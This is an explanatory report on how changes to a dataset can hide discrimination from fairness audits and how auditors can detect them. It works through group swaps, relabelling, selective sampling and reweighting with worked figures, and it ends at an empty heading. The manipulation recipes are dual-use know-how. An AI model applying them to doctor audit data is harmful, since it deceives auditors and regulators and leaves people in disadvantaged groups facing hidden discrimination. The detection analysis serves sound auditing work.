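# Altered data in fairness audits: how changes to a dataset can hide discrimination, and how far an auditor can detect them

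## What a fairness audit measures and who supplies the data

A fairness audit checks whether a decision system treats one group of people worse than another. The auditor takes a set of records, each describing a person, their group and the decision they received, and compares how the groups fared. Lenders and employers now make many of their decisions with statistical models, and fairness audits are a common way to look for discrimination in them. The organisation under audit usually supplies the records, so an auditor can choose a sensible measure, compute it correctly and still reach the wrong answer if someone changed the records first.

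Most of these systems are classifiers, which take in a description of a person and return one of two answers, such as accept or reject. Developers usually build a classifier by fitting it to past cases. Its features, written X, are the facts it uses, such as income, education and answers to a questionnaire. The outcome label Y is the recorded truth about the person, with Y = 1 for someone who was qualified or who repaid the loan. The decision Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the classifier's answer, with Ŷ = 1 for acceptance. The protected attribute S is the person's recorded group, such as sex or race.

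Leaving the protected attribute S out of the features does not prevent discrimination, because a model can often predict S from the other features (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*). Auditors therefore tend to look at a model's results rather than its inputs.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for something, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, and that 250 people in each group are qualified. The system's decisions come out like this:

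| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 225 | 150 |
| Qualified, rejected | 25 | 100 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 75 | 25 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 175 | 225 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| True positive rate (share of the qualified who get in) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate (share of the unqualified who get in) | 0.30 | 0.10 |

### The four measures

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates:

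P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

The vertical bar means "among people with". The system accepts 300 of 500 people in A and 175 of 500 in B. The rates are 0.60 and 0.35, so the system fails.

The disparate-impact ratio turns the same comparison into a single number. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, define it as the smaller acceptance rate divided by the larger:

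DI = min[P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A), P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)] / max[P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A), P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)]

In this example, the ratio is 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.583. Equal rates would give 1, and the customary threshold is 0.8. The system would have to accept 240 people from group B, 65 more than it did, to reach 0.8 without changing its decisions on group A.

Equal acceptance rates are a weak guarantee of fairness. Hardt and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, object that a system can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. In the example, if the system accepted 300 people from B at random, about 150 would be qualified and 150 unqualified. The ratio of acceptance rates would be 1, but the qualified people in B would be no better off than before.

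Equality of opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in response, looks only at people who deserve a favourable decision. It requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = 1)

The system accepts 225 of the 250 qualified people in A, a rate of 0.90, and 150 of the 250 in B, a rate of 0.60. It therefore turns away 10% of the qualified people in A and 40% of those in B.

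Equalized odds is stricter. It requires equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0

The false positive rates are 75/250 = 0.30 for A and 25/250 = 0.10 for B, so the system fails this test too. An unqualified person from A is three times as likely to get in as an unqualified person from B.

A short identity connects all of these. Within any group,

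acceptance rate = true positive rate × share qualified + false positive rate × share unqualified

For A this gives 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60, and for B it gives 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.35. A system that satisfies equalized odds will also satisfy demographic parity when both groups have the same share of qualified people, but it need not when the shares differ. If only 150 people in B were qualified, a classifier that never made a mistake would accept 50% of A and 30% of B. It would satisfy equalized odds but have a disparate-impact ratio of 0.6. The auditor's choice of measure can therefore decide the result, as can the recorded share of qualified people in each group.

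Hardt and colleagues call measures like these four "oblivious". They depend only on the joint distribution of Ŷ, S and Y, meaning how often each combination of decision, group and outcome label occurs. Each variable has two values, so there are eight combinations, and the table above gives their counts. An auditor can therefore compute every measure without seeing the features or the inside of the model, which the company may regard as a trade secret. But whoever controls the eight counts also controls the result. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) acknowledge something close to this in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, in a footnote to their definition of disparate impact, where they say that they evaluate it on the given dataset, without reference to any wider population.

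### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

The 0.8 threshold and the term "disparate impact" come from American employment law. The US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971) concerned a power station in North Carolina where the company had openly confined Black employees to one department, whose best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs anywhere else in the plant. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act took effect and banned discrimination in employment, the company began to require new employees outside that department to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to holding a high-school diploma. These requirements disqualified Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants, and the company could not show that they had much to do with performing the jobs.

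The lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful anyway, because the Act covers "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". In law, a practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but falls more heavily on one group, whatever the employer intended. Lawyers call intentional discrimination "disparate treatment". A disparate impact is not unlawful in itself, because an employer can defend the practice by showing business necessity.

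The four-fifths rule followed seven years later in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), issued with three other federal agencies. Under the guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", and a rate above four-fifths generally does not. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the other three rates by the highest gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Only the last is below four-fifths, so a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes.

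The agencies wrote that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition". They wanted a practical way to point enforcement staff towards serious discrepancies. A gap smaller than the rule's threshold may still count if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying, while a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small or a recruitment drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants.

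Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, show the problem with small numbers by comparing two firms. One hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women; the other hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both fail the four-fifths rule because women's hiring rate is only 0.67 of men's. But if the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated discrimination against men. In a standard two-sample test, the gap in hiring rates is about 1.6 standard errors at the large firm and about 0.5 at the small one, where a standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance. The conventional 5% significance level requires about 2, so even the large firm's gap falls short.

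In the 1,000-applicant example, the gap is nearly 8 standard errors, so chance is not a serious explanation. But this test assumes the records are accurate and checks only whether chance could have produced the difference. If someone has altered the file, the test still produces a result, with no sign of the alteration.

American courts have generally declined to treat the four-fifths rule as decisive. According to Raghavan and Kim's summary of the case law, an employer can win after failing the test or lose after passing it. Statistics matter mainly at the start of a case, which has three steps. The complainant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the complainant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's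 needs with less disparate impact.

Even if the threshold is only a screening device, employers have a motive to stay above it. Under the guidelines, an employer whose selection process has no adverse impact does not have to validate it, that is, produce evidence that the process predicts job performance. Validation is technical and expensive, and Raghavan and Kim observe that employers have had strong incentives to avoid triggering this requirement.

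### Disparate impact in US law in December 2026

Disparate-impact liability remains in federal statute, but the executive branch has largely stopped supporting it. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court extended it to the Fair Housing Act in 2015. In 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281 to curb it. The most important step since then is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued on 9 June 2026.

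The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability based on unequal results alone and so push employers towards decisions based on race. The Office reads Title VII as forbidding only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and it treats aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements as presumptively job-related. These positions are in tension with *Griggs*, which concerned aptitude tests and an employer whom the lower courts had cleared of bad intent. The Office responds that the facts of that case still carried a serious risk of intentional discrimination.

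The opinion's legal effect is narrower than its argument might suggest. The law firm Epstein Becker Green stresses in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute, and that it binds only the EEOC. Private lawsuits and claims under state law also survive, as the National Law Review noted in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An employer with a low ratio may therefore have little to fear from the EEOC but still be sued by a rejected applicant under Title VII or under a state statute, which sets its own terms.

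In December 2025 the Justice Department also rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, which governs recipients of federal money, saying that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact standard for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

The EEOC may soon rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. In July, the National Law Review reported that the government's regulatory agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027, which would leave other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines. The EEOC has since sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. As of early December, the EEOC appears not to have published a final rule.

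### Who holds the records

Lafargue and colleagues describe an audit with three parties. The curator, usually the organisation under audit, assembles the data and has the full dataset and the classifier. The auditor is an outside party that computes the required measures and decides whether the system passes, using only what the curator discloses, typically a subset of the records. A supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator or a court-appointed expert, can obtain the full dataset, recompute the measures and check whether the auditor's subset was representative. Not every audit reaches this stage, so the curator may be the only party that sees all the records. In practice, an auditor's access varies with its legal powers.

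Early technical work mostly assumed that the data's curator was honest. Feldman and colleagues imagine Alice, who runs a decision algorithm, and Bob, who has to verify the algorithm without access to it. They assume that Alice is not lying about her use of the protected attribute, but concede that a lying Alice might be more plausible and would be much harder to detect. Their certification test does not depend on Alice's intentions, but it does require a genuine dataset.

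In American employment practice, too, the employer keeps the records. The guidelines ask employers to keep information on the impact of their selection procedures, though employers with many applicants may keep only a sample if it is appropriate and large enough. If an employer keeps no data and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data. The employer also partly determines the number of applicants, which is the denominator of the selection rate. According to the EEOC's 1979 answers, the exact meaning of "applicant" depends on the employer's own recruitment procedures, and a person who voluntarily withdraws at any stage, even informally, is not counted.

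The federal government holds some demographic reports that employers must file. These describe workforces rather than applicants, but employers do not prepare them for a particular audit. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the filing requirement.

Which records the auditor receives also matters. A lender might train its classifier on loans from the past ten years (the training data), give the auditor 1,000 recent applications (the audit data), and then use the system on everyone who applies next year (the population it decides about). Altering the training data may change the classifier and therefore the decisions people receive, while altering only the audit data changes the auditor's figures without affecting any decisions.

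A ratio of 0.583 describes the audit data. It is a good estimate for the population only if the audit data resemble a random draw from it, and they can fail to do so for innocent reasons, such as a change in who applies. The disparate-impact ratio requires only S and Ŷ, but equality of opportunity and equalized odds also require the outcome label Y. A lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so for them Y is an estimate, usually made by the curator.

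## Which changes to the data move which fairness measure

A curator who wants a better audit result can change the group recorded for some people, change their outcome labels, or choose which records to hand over. These are all forms of data reshaping, meaning that they alter the joint distribution of features, labels, decisions and groups, but they don't all affect the same fairness measures. A change may improve the disparate-impact ratio without affecting the error rates, or narrow the gap in true positive rates between groups without affecting the ratio.

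### Why the group records can change while the model stays the same

The joint distribution of features, outcome labels and groups splits into three factors:

P(x, y, s) = P(y) × P(x | y) × P(s | x, y)

The first factor, P(y), is the share of people with each outcome label. The second, P(x | y), is the class-conditional distribution, which describes the features of people with the same label, such as the incomes of everyone who repaid. The last, P(s | x, y), is how often people with given features and a given label belong to each group. This factorization is an identity of probability, so it holds for any dataset.

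A classifier trained without the protected attribute s is fitted only to pairs of features x and labels y, so it depends only on P(y) and P(x | y). Two datasets with the same P(y) and P(x | y) but different P(s | x, y) produce the same model, apart from any randomness in training.

The audit, by contrast, depends on all three. Write f(x) = 1 if the model accepts a person with features x, and f(x) = 0 if it rejects them. Group A's true positive rate is then

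TPR(A) = Σ f(x) P(x | Y = 1) P(A | x, Y = 1) / Σ P(x | Y = 1) P(A | x, Y = 1)

where both sums run over all combinations of features. This is an average of the model's decisions on qualified people, and the weights depend on how often people with those features belong to A. If the curator changes the weights, the average changes, even though the model and the applicants' features are the same as before. The false positive rate works the same way among the unqualified, and the acceptance rate combines the two.

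Changing which group applicants are recorded in cannot change the system's overall rates. In the 1,000-applicant table, the system accepts 375 of the 500 qualified people (0.75) and 100 of the 500 unqualified people (0.20). As long as each group keeps 250 qualified members, the two true positive rates must average 0.75. A curator who re-records groups therefore closes the gap by raising B's rate and lowering A's.

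The argument fails if the model takes S as an input. Training then depends on P(s | x, y) too, and an auditor who reruns the model on an altered record may get a different decision from the one in the file. The argument also fails if the developer uses the group records in training in another way. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) describes models that do not use S when making decisions, a common legal restriction, but are trained with a fairness constraint computed from S. *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) shows that false group records can then produce a classifier that is much less fair on the true population than the constraint requires. Hardt and colleagues propose correcting an unfair score with a separate threshold for each group, which also depends on the group records.

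### Re-recording people's groups

Suppose the model does not use S. Among the qualified, the curator makes 37 swaps, each of which re-records one accepted person from A as a member of B and one rejected person from B as a member of A.

Of the qualified people in group A, 225 − 37 = 188 are now accepted and 25 + 37 = 62 rejected, a true positive rate of 188/250 = 0.752. In group B, 187 are accepted and 63 rejected, a rate of 0.748. The acceptance rates become 263/500 = 0.526 and 212/500 = 0.424, and the disparate-impact ratio rises from 0.583 to 0.806. The file now passes the four-fifths rule and satisfies equality of opportunity to within one person.

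The altered data still fail equalized odds because the curator has not changed the records of unqualified people, whose acceptance rates remain 0.30 in A and 0.10 in B. An auditor who computes only the ratio and the true positive rates will miss this difference.

To remove the remaining gap, the curator can make 25 more swaps among the unqualified. Each group then has 50 accepted and 200 rejected unqualified people, and every measure passes:

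| | A, original | B, original | A, 37 swaps | B, 37 swaps | A, 62 swaps | B, 62 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 225 | 150 | 188 | 187 | 188 | 187 |
| Qualified, rejected | 25 | 100 | 62 | 63 | 62 | 63 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 75 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 175 | 225 | 175 | 225 | 200 | 200 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.526 | 0.424 | 0.476 | 0.474 |
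| True positive rate | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.752 | 0.748 |
| False positive rate | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Disparate-impact ratio | 0.583 | | 0.806 | | 0.996 | |

The 62 swaps change 124 records, about one in eight, but no decisions. Retraining on the altered file would give the same model.

An auditor who compares column totals with trusted figures will find nothing wrong. Each group still has 500 people, the overall totals are still 500 qualified people and 475 acceptances, and the distribution of every feature is the same. Even the link between group and label is unchanged, because each group still has 250 qualified members.

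The swaps change the link between S and Ŷ. Because the decision is a function of the features, they also change the link between S and the features. Among qualified people whom the system rejected, A's share rises from 20% (25 of 125) to nearly 50% (62 of 125). Among qualified people whom the system accepted, it falls from 60% to 50%. So people with features that lead to rejection now belong to A much more often than before. The four fairness measures don't use the features, so an auditor can detect this change only by comparing the file with trusted records that hold both features and groups.

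Lafargue and colleagues study a similar manipulation. Their replacement method edits only S and Ŷ, one record at a time, and at each step makes the edit that raises the disparate-impact ratio most. It leaves the distribution of X unchanged. They designed it for audits in which the auditor receives the decisions but cannot run the model. If the auditor can run the model, an edited decision will not match the model's output, but an edited group will cause no mismatch if the model ignores S. The swaps above are therefore harder to catch this way. The 37 swaps involve only people with Y = 1, and Lafargue and colleagues point out that with this restriction, a method for raising the disparate-impact ratio also works on the true positive rates.

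An auditor who can obtain the original file, however, has a good chance of finding the swaps made by the replacement method. When Lafargue and colleagues tested the method on Adult, a standard dataset drawn from the US census, it produced one of the smallest shifts of all the methods tested by Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. But the shift was infinite by KL divergence, which is based on the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities. KL divergence becomes infinite when the altered file contains a combination of features, group and decision that never occurs in the original. In a file with many features, almost every person has a unique combination, so changing one person's recorded group usually creates a combination that the original doesn't contain.

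### Innocent errors in the group records

Careless errors in recording people's groups also make a system look fairer than it is, but much less efficiently. Lamy and colleagues consider errors that don't depend on features or labels. If a fraction α of the people recorded in one group really belong to the other, and a fraction β of those recorded in the other really belong to the first, the measured gap in acceptance rates is the true gap multiplied by (1 − α − β). If both fractions are 10%, the gap of 0.25 in the example shrinks to 0.20, and the ratio of the two rates rises only to 0.65.

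Random swaps would have to move about 145 people from each group to bring the ratio to 0.8. Deliberate swaps need to move only 37, because each one adds an acceptance to B and takes one from A. After k deliberate swaps the ratio is (175 + k)/(300 − k), and 37 is the smallest k that brings it to at least 0.8.

The same distinction appears in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019). They prove that, under certain conditions, correcting a classifier's bias with group records that contain errors will not increase the bias. One condition is that, among people with the same true label and true group, errors in the recorded group are unrelated to the classifier's decision. The swaps break this condition because, among the qualified people who truly belong to A, the curator moved 37 of the 225 whom the system accepted and none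 of the 25 whom it rejected. Awasthi and colleagues show by counterexample that even a moderate violation can leave the corrected classifier more biased than the original.

Small groups are easier to manipulate. If B had only 100 members, with the same rates as before, 12 swaps would bring the ratio above 0.8. That is 24 changed records in a file of 600, or 4%, compared with 7.4% in the original example. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, give a general bound for an adversary who controls a randomly chosen fraction α of the data. If a group makes up a share r of the data, its measured acceptance rate under a fixed classifier can move by at most

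α / ((1 − α) r + α)

When α is 5%, the bound is 0.095 for a group that makes up half the data and 0.345 for one that makes up a tenth. A curator who chooses which records to alter is more powerful than this adversary, so may be able to exceed the bound. Still, the bound shows why a reassuring figure needs more checking for a small minority than for a large group.

### Re-recording outcome labels

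Now suppose the curator leaves the groups unchanged and re-records 83 of B's 100 rejected qualified people as unqualified. B then has 167 qualified people, of whom the system accepted 150. B's true positive rate rises from 0.60 to 0.898, almost exactly A's 0.90, so the file passes equality of opportunity.

The ratio stays at 0.583 whatever the curator does to the labels, because it depends only on groups and decisions. The system still accepts 175 of the 500 people in B.

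The false positive rates get further apart. B now has 333 people labeled unqualified, and the system accepted 25 of them, a rate of 0.075. An unqualified person from A is now four times as likely to be accepted as one from B, up from three times. To pass equalized odds as well, the curator has to relabel people in A. If the curator changes 148 labels, re-recording 87 people in B instead of 83 and 61 accepted unqualified people in A as qualified, both groups have a true positive rate of 0.920 and a false positive rate of 0.074. In the altered file, 62% of A and 33% of B are labeled qualified, which accounts for the whole gap in acceptance rates. Equalized odds cannot detect the disparity because it is now in the labels rather than the decisions.

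Relabelling people leaves more signs in the data than re-recording their groups. The 83 relabelled people keep their features but change from qualified to unqualified, so P(X | Y) changes. They make up 14% of everyone labelled unqualified in the altered file, and they resemble qualified people more than the others with that label do. The number of people labelled qualified falls from 500 to 417. Among rejected people in B, the share labelled qualified drops from 31% to 5%.

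Even so, the labels of the 83 people are very hard to contradict, because all of them were rejected. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, describe such errors as among the most difficult to correct, because a firm that labels a qualified person as unqualified and rejects them never observes the outcome that would show the label was wrong. However, the lender accepted the 61 people in A, so repayment records exist for them and an auditor can ask for those records.

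The effect also depends on whose labels are wrong. Liao and Naghizadeh model a past decision-maker who recognised only a fixed fraction of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group, regardless of their features. A rule trained on such data to equalise acceptance rates or true positive rates still equalises them on correct data, but one trained to equalise false positive rates does not. In the example, if the curator had picked the 83 people at random from B's 250 qualified members, about 50 of them would have been people the system accepted. The false positive rate would have risen from 0.10 to about 0.22, but the true positive rate would have stayed at about 0.60, because random errors don't change the share of accepted people among those still labelled qualified. To raise the true positive rate, the errors have to fall mainly on people the system rejected, and an auditor with a trusted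 sample of labels can look for that pattern.

Different measures also respond differently to the same errors in real data. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) applies a sensitivity analysis to records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The records show a false positive rate of 0.23 and a false negative rate of 0.48 for white defendants. For each measure, the analysis calculates how many label errors among white defendants would make their rate equal to that of Black defendants. Some level of label error would remove each difference, but that level varies by measure, so no single assumption about label errors removes all the differences.

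Recent work on medical and other images calls the general problem "ruler bias", because auditors measure the system against the labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports experiments with models that mark which pixels belong to an object. The experimenters corrupted the labels but kept a clean set for comparison. When they raised corruption from 50% to 75% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the gap between groups measured against the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

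Bad labels can also create an apparent disparity. *False Confidence* (2026) studied software that outlines neck bones in medical images, and scored the same outputs against two sets of labels. None of 63 comparisons between groups was statistically significant with experts' labels, but 11 were with labels produced by another model. Both models had learned partly from the same expert labels and so agreed too closely, which shrank the variation within each group about fourfold and made small gaps look significant. Nobody in either study was trying to deceive anyone, so an auditor should ask who or what produced the outcome labels even when there is no reason to suspect the curator.

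Changing 83 labels in an audit file hides a disparity by improving the disadvantaged group's figures, but the same relabelling can widen the disparity if it reaches the training data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments that flipped the labels of some qualified people in the disadvantaged group before training. On several datasets, the trained model's true positive rate fell for that group and stayed about the same for the advantaged group.

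### Selecting records by group and label

The last change involves no false records. Instead, the curator changes the share of qualified people in a group, which moves the acceptance rate even when the error rates are fixed. For group B, with a qualified share π,

acceptance rate of B = 0.60π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.10 + 0.50π

A's acceptance rate is 0.60, so B needs a rate of 0.48 to reach the four-fifths rule's threshold ratio of 0.80, which requires π = 0.76. The curator can achieve this by disclosing all of A's records but only 250 of B's, with 190 qualified and 60 unqualified people drawn at random within each category. The system accepted about 114 of the 190 and 6 of the 60, for a total of 120 out of 250, or 0.48.

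B's true positive rate stays at 114/190 = 0.60 and its false positive rate at 6/60 = 0.10, so the file still fails equality of opportunity and equalized odds. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that a fixed classifier's true and false positive rates stay the same if the qualified share within a group changes but the features of its qualified and unqualified members do not. The group's acceptance rate changes linearly with the qualified share. The slope is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which in the example is 0.50 for B and 0.60 for A.

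They also prove that a classifier better than chance cannot satisfy demographic parity both before and after the groups' qualified shares change, unless the changes in the two groups exactly offset each other. Demographic parity in one sample is therefore weak evidence of parity in a population with different qualified shares. The same result lets an auditor undo the selection. An auditor who knows from another source that half of B's applicants are qualified can use the error rates in the disclosed sample to recover B's original acceptance rate and the ratio of 0.583. This works only if, within each category, the curator chose records without regard to decisions or features.

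The selection preserves the distribution of features among each group's qualified and unqualified members, P(X | Y, S), but not among all qualified or all unqualified people, P(X | Y), because the two groups' features differ and B now makes up a different share of each category. The change shows in the system's acceptance rate for all unqualified people, which was 20% in the full file and is 26% (81 of 310) in the disclosed file. To preserve P(X | Y), a curator would have to select by label alone, which gives both groups the same qualified share. In this example, the ratio then cannot rise above 0.60/0.90 = 0.67, however many unqualified people the curator leaves out.

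Since every disclosed record is genuine, checking individual records against outside sources will not expose the selection. The signs of it are that B's qualified share is 76% instead of 50% and that 250 people are missing. The qualified share can also shift for innocent reasons. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) gives the example of a disease that becomes more common among women after a new contraceptive pill enters the market, or in any group after doctors update the diagnostic criteria. An unusual qualified share is therefore a reason to ask how the curator drew the sample, but it does not prove manipulation.

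If the curator also selects by decision, the error rates change too. Leaving out 83 of B's rejected qualified people raises its true positive rate to 150/167 = 0.898, just as relabelling them does, and also raises the ratio to 0.70. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2019) and Lafargue and colleagues both solve the optimisation problem of finding the selection that passes with the least detectable change.

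The error rates stay the same only for a classifier that already exists. A model trained on the selected records may have different error rates, because the share of each group that is qualified in the training data affects what the model learns. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) found in *FairBalance*, using eight datasets, that models tended to violate equalized odds more when these shares differed more between groups.

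### The changes side by side

No single check detects all of these changes. Column totals reveal the relabelling and the selection but not the swaps. Checking individual records against an outside source can reveal the swaps but not the selection. In the table, "ratio" means the disparate-impact ratio, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

| Change | Measures it moves | Statistics it preserves | Trace it leaves |
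|---|---|---|---|
| 37 group swaps among the qualified (74 records) | Ratio, 0.583 to 0.806; TPRs, 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.752 and 0.748. FPRs stay at 0.30 and 0.10, so equalized odds still fails | All single-variable totals; P(X \| Y); the link between S and Y; the trained model, if training ignores S | P(S \| X) and the link between S and Ŷ change; 74 people's groups conflict with outside records |
| 37 swaps among the qualified and 25 among the unqualified (124 records) | All four; ratio 0.996, TPRs 0.752 and 0.748, FPRs 0.20 and 0.20 | The same as for 37 swaps | The same, with 124 conflicting records and a larger change in P(S \| X) |
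| Relabelling 83 rejected qualified people in B as unqualified | B's TPR, 0.60 to 0.898; B's FPR, 0.10 to 0.075. Ratio stays at 0.583 | P(X); P(S \| X); the link between S and Ŷ | P(X \| Y) changes; B's qualified share falls from 50% to 33%; few rejected people in B have a qualified label |
| Selecting B's records so that 76% are qualified | Ratio, 0.583 to 0.80. TPRs and FPRs stay the same | P(X \| Y, S); both error rates of a fixed classifier; the truth of every record | B's qualified share rises from 50% to 76%; P(X), P(X \| Y) and group sizes change; records are missing |

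## Selecting or reweighting records so that a sample passes

Many different samples of the same records can pass a fairness audit. A curator who wants to avoid suspicion will look for one that differs as little as possible from the true data. Lafargue and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

minimise d(P, Q) over all distributions P with DI(P) ≥ 0.8

Here Q is the joint distribution in the true data, P is the distribution from which the curator draws the audit data, DI is the disparate-impact ratio, and d measures how far apart two distributions are. The choice of d determines whether the curator changes how often each record appears (KL divergence) or what the records contain (Wasserstein distance).

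### Reweighting records

The KL divergence of P from Q is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(z) log [P(z) / Q(z)]

where the sum runs over every combination z of features, group, label and decision. Because the divergence is infinite if P contains a combination missing from Q, the closest passing distribution uses only records that already exist and gives them new weights. The best weight for record i has an exponential form:

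wᵢ = exp(ξ · Φᵢ) / Z

Φᵢ lists the facts about the record that the curator needs to control, such as whether it describes an accepted member of group B. The curator sets the numbers ξ so that the weighted totals reach the desired values, and Z makes the weights average 1.

Suppose the curator of the 1,000-applicant file wants a ratio of 0.806. The auditor may already know the group sizes and the overall acceptance rate, so the curator keeps them at 500 each and 47.5%. These requirements determine all four totals, and every record in the same row gets the same weight:

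| | Records | Weighted total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepted | 300 | 263 | 0.877 |
| A, rejected | 200 | 237 | 1.185 |
| B, accepted | 175 | 212 | 1.211 |
| B, rejected | 325 | 288 | 0.886 |

The 37 group swaps described earlier produce these same totals, so an auditor who sees only groups and decisions cannot tell the two manipulations apart. Both have a KL divergence of 0.011 on those two columns. When the comparison includes the features, the divergence stays at 0.011 for the reweighting but usually becomes infinite for the swaps.

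The curator can turn the weights into a file by treating them as relative chances of including each record. Without repeating anyone, the file can include up to 826 of the 1,000 records, leaving out 83 accepted and 4 rejected people from A and 87 rejected people from B. As with the earlier selection by group and label, an auditor who checked the records one by one would find nothing wrong.

An auditor would learn more from the totals. If the curator chooses at random within each row, the qualified share falls from 50% to 45% in A and rises to 54% in B. People with features that lead to rejection become more common in A and less common in B. The true positive rates are 0.87 in A and 0.67 in B, so the sample still fails equality of opportunity. To pass that measure too, the curator has to add requirements about labels, which moves the sample further from the true data. The sample is also missing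 174 people, which an auditor can notice by asking how many applications the organisation received.

### Moving records

Under Wasserstein distance, a small edit is cheap and replacing one person with a very different one is expensive. The best solution moves each record z to the point x that minimises

‖x − z‖² − λ f(x)

where f(x) is the model's acceptance score. The number λ sets how much a change in the score is worth. It is positive for group B, whose scores the curator wants to raise, and negative for group A.

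People close to the line between acceptance and rejection need the smallest edits to change their outcome. If the model narrowly rejected an applicant from B, the curator might raise that applicant's recorded income slightly so that the model accepts the edited record. Rerunning the model on the supplied features would therefore not expose the manipulation.

However, the formula can produce impossible values. Lafargue and colleagues give the examples of an age of 1.002 and an age of −1. In a variant of the method, they move each edited feature to the nearest value that occurs in the data. This removes the impossible ages, but the combination of values may still not match any real person, and on the Adult census data the KL divergence was still infinite.

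In their results for Adult, the two distances rank the manipulations in opposite order. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the methods that move records shifted the data by 0.08 to 0.13 in Wasserstein distance, compared with 0.28 to 0.35 for reweighting. The KL divergence was 0.02 to 0.03 for reweighting and infinite for the methods that move records. An auditor who computes only one of these distances may therefore miss a manipulation designed to keep that distance small.

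A compromise method did well on both measures, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.06 and a KL divergence of 0.03. It replaces records with copies of other real records, choosing the replacements that raise the ratio most for the distance moved. If the curator hands over the whole altered file, an auditor can count the resulting exact duplicates, which should otherwise be rare in a file with many detailed features.

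Both calculations can be used honestly. Developers use similar ones to repair biased training data, and auditors can use them to decide whether a gap between groups is due to chance. *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections* (Si, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) measures how far the audit data would have to move before the classifier satisfied a given fairness measure. The test rejects the hypothesis that the classifier is fair if this distance is larger than chance would explain. It puts an infinite penalty on changing a person's group or label, so only features can move, and it can rule out impossible values of a categorical feature in the same way. The solution also shows which applicants' features would have to change for the gap to disappear.

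The result depends on how the auditor measures the distance between two people, a problem that *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (2020) points out in an earlier test of this kind. That paper leaves robustness to adversarial attacks for future work, so an auditor should not expect such a test to expose a doctored file. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) extends the approach to models that predict a number.

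When the data are close to the nearest fair distribution, an auditor has only weak evidence of unfairness, and a dishonest curator needs to change little to make a sample pass. Unfairness is therefore hardest to prove and easiest to hide in systems that fall just short of a threshold.

### A selection designed to escape notice

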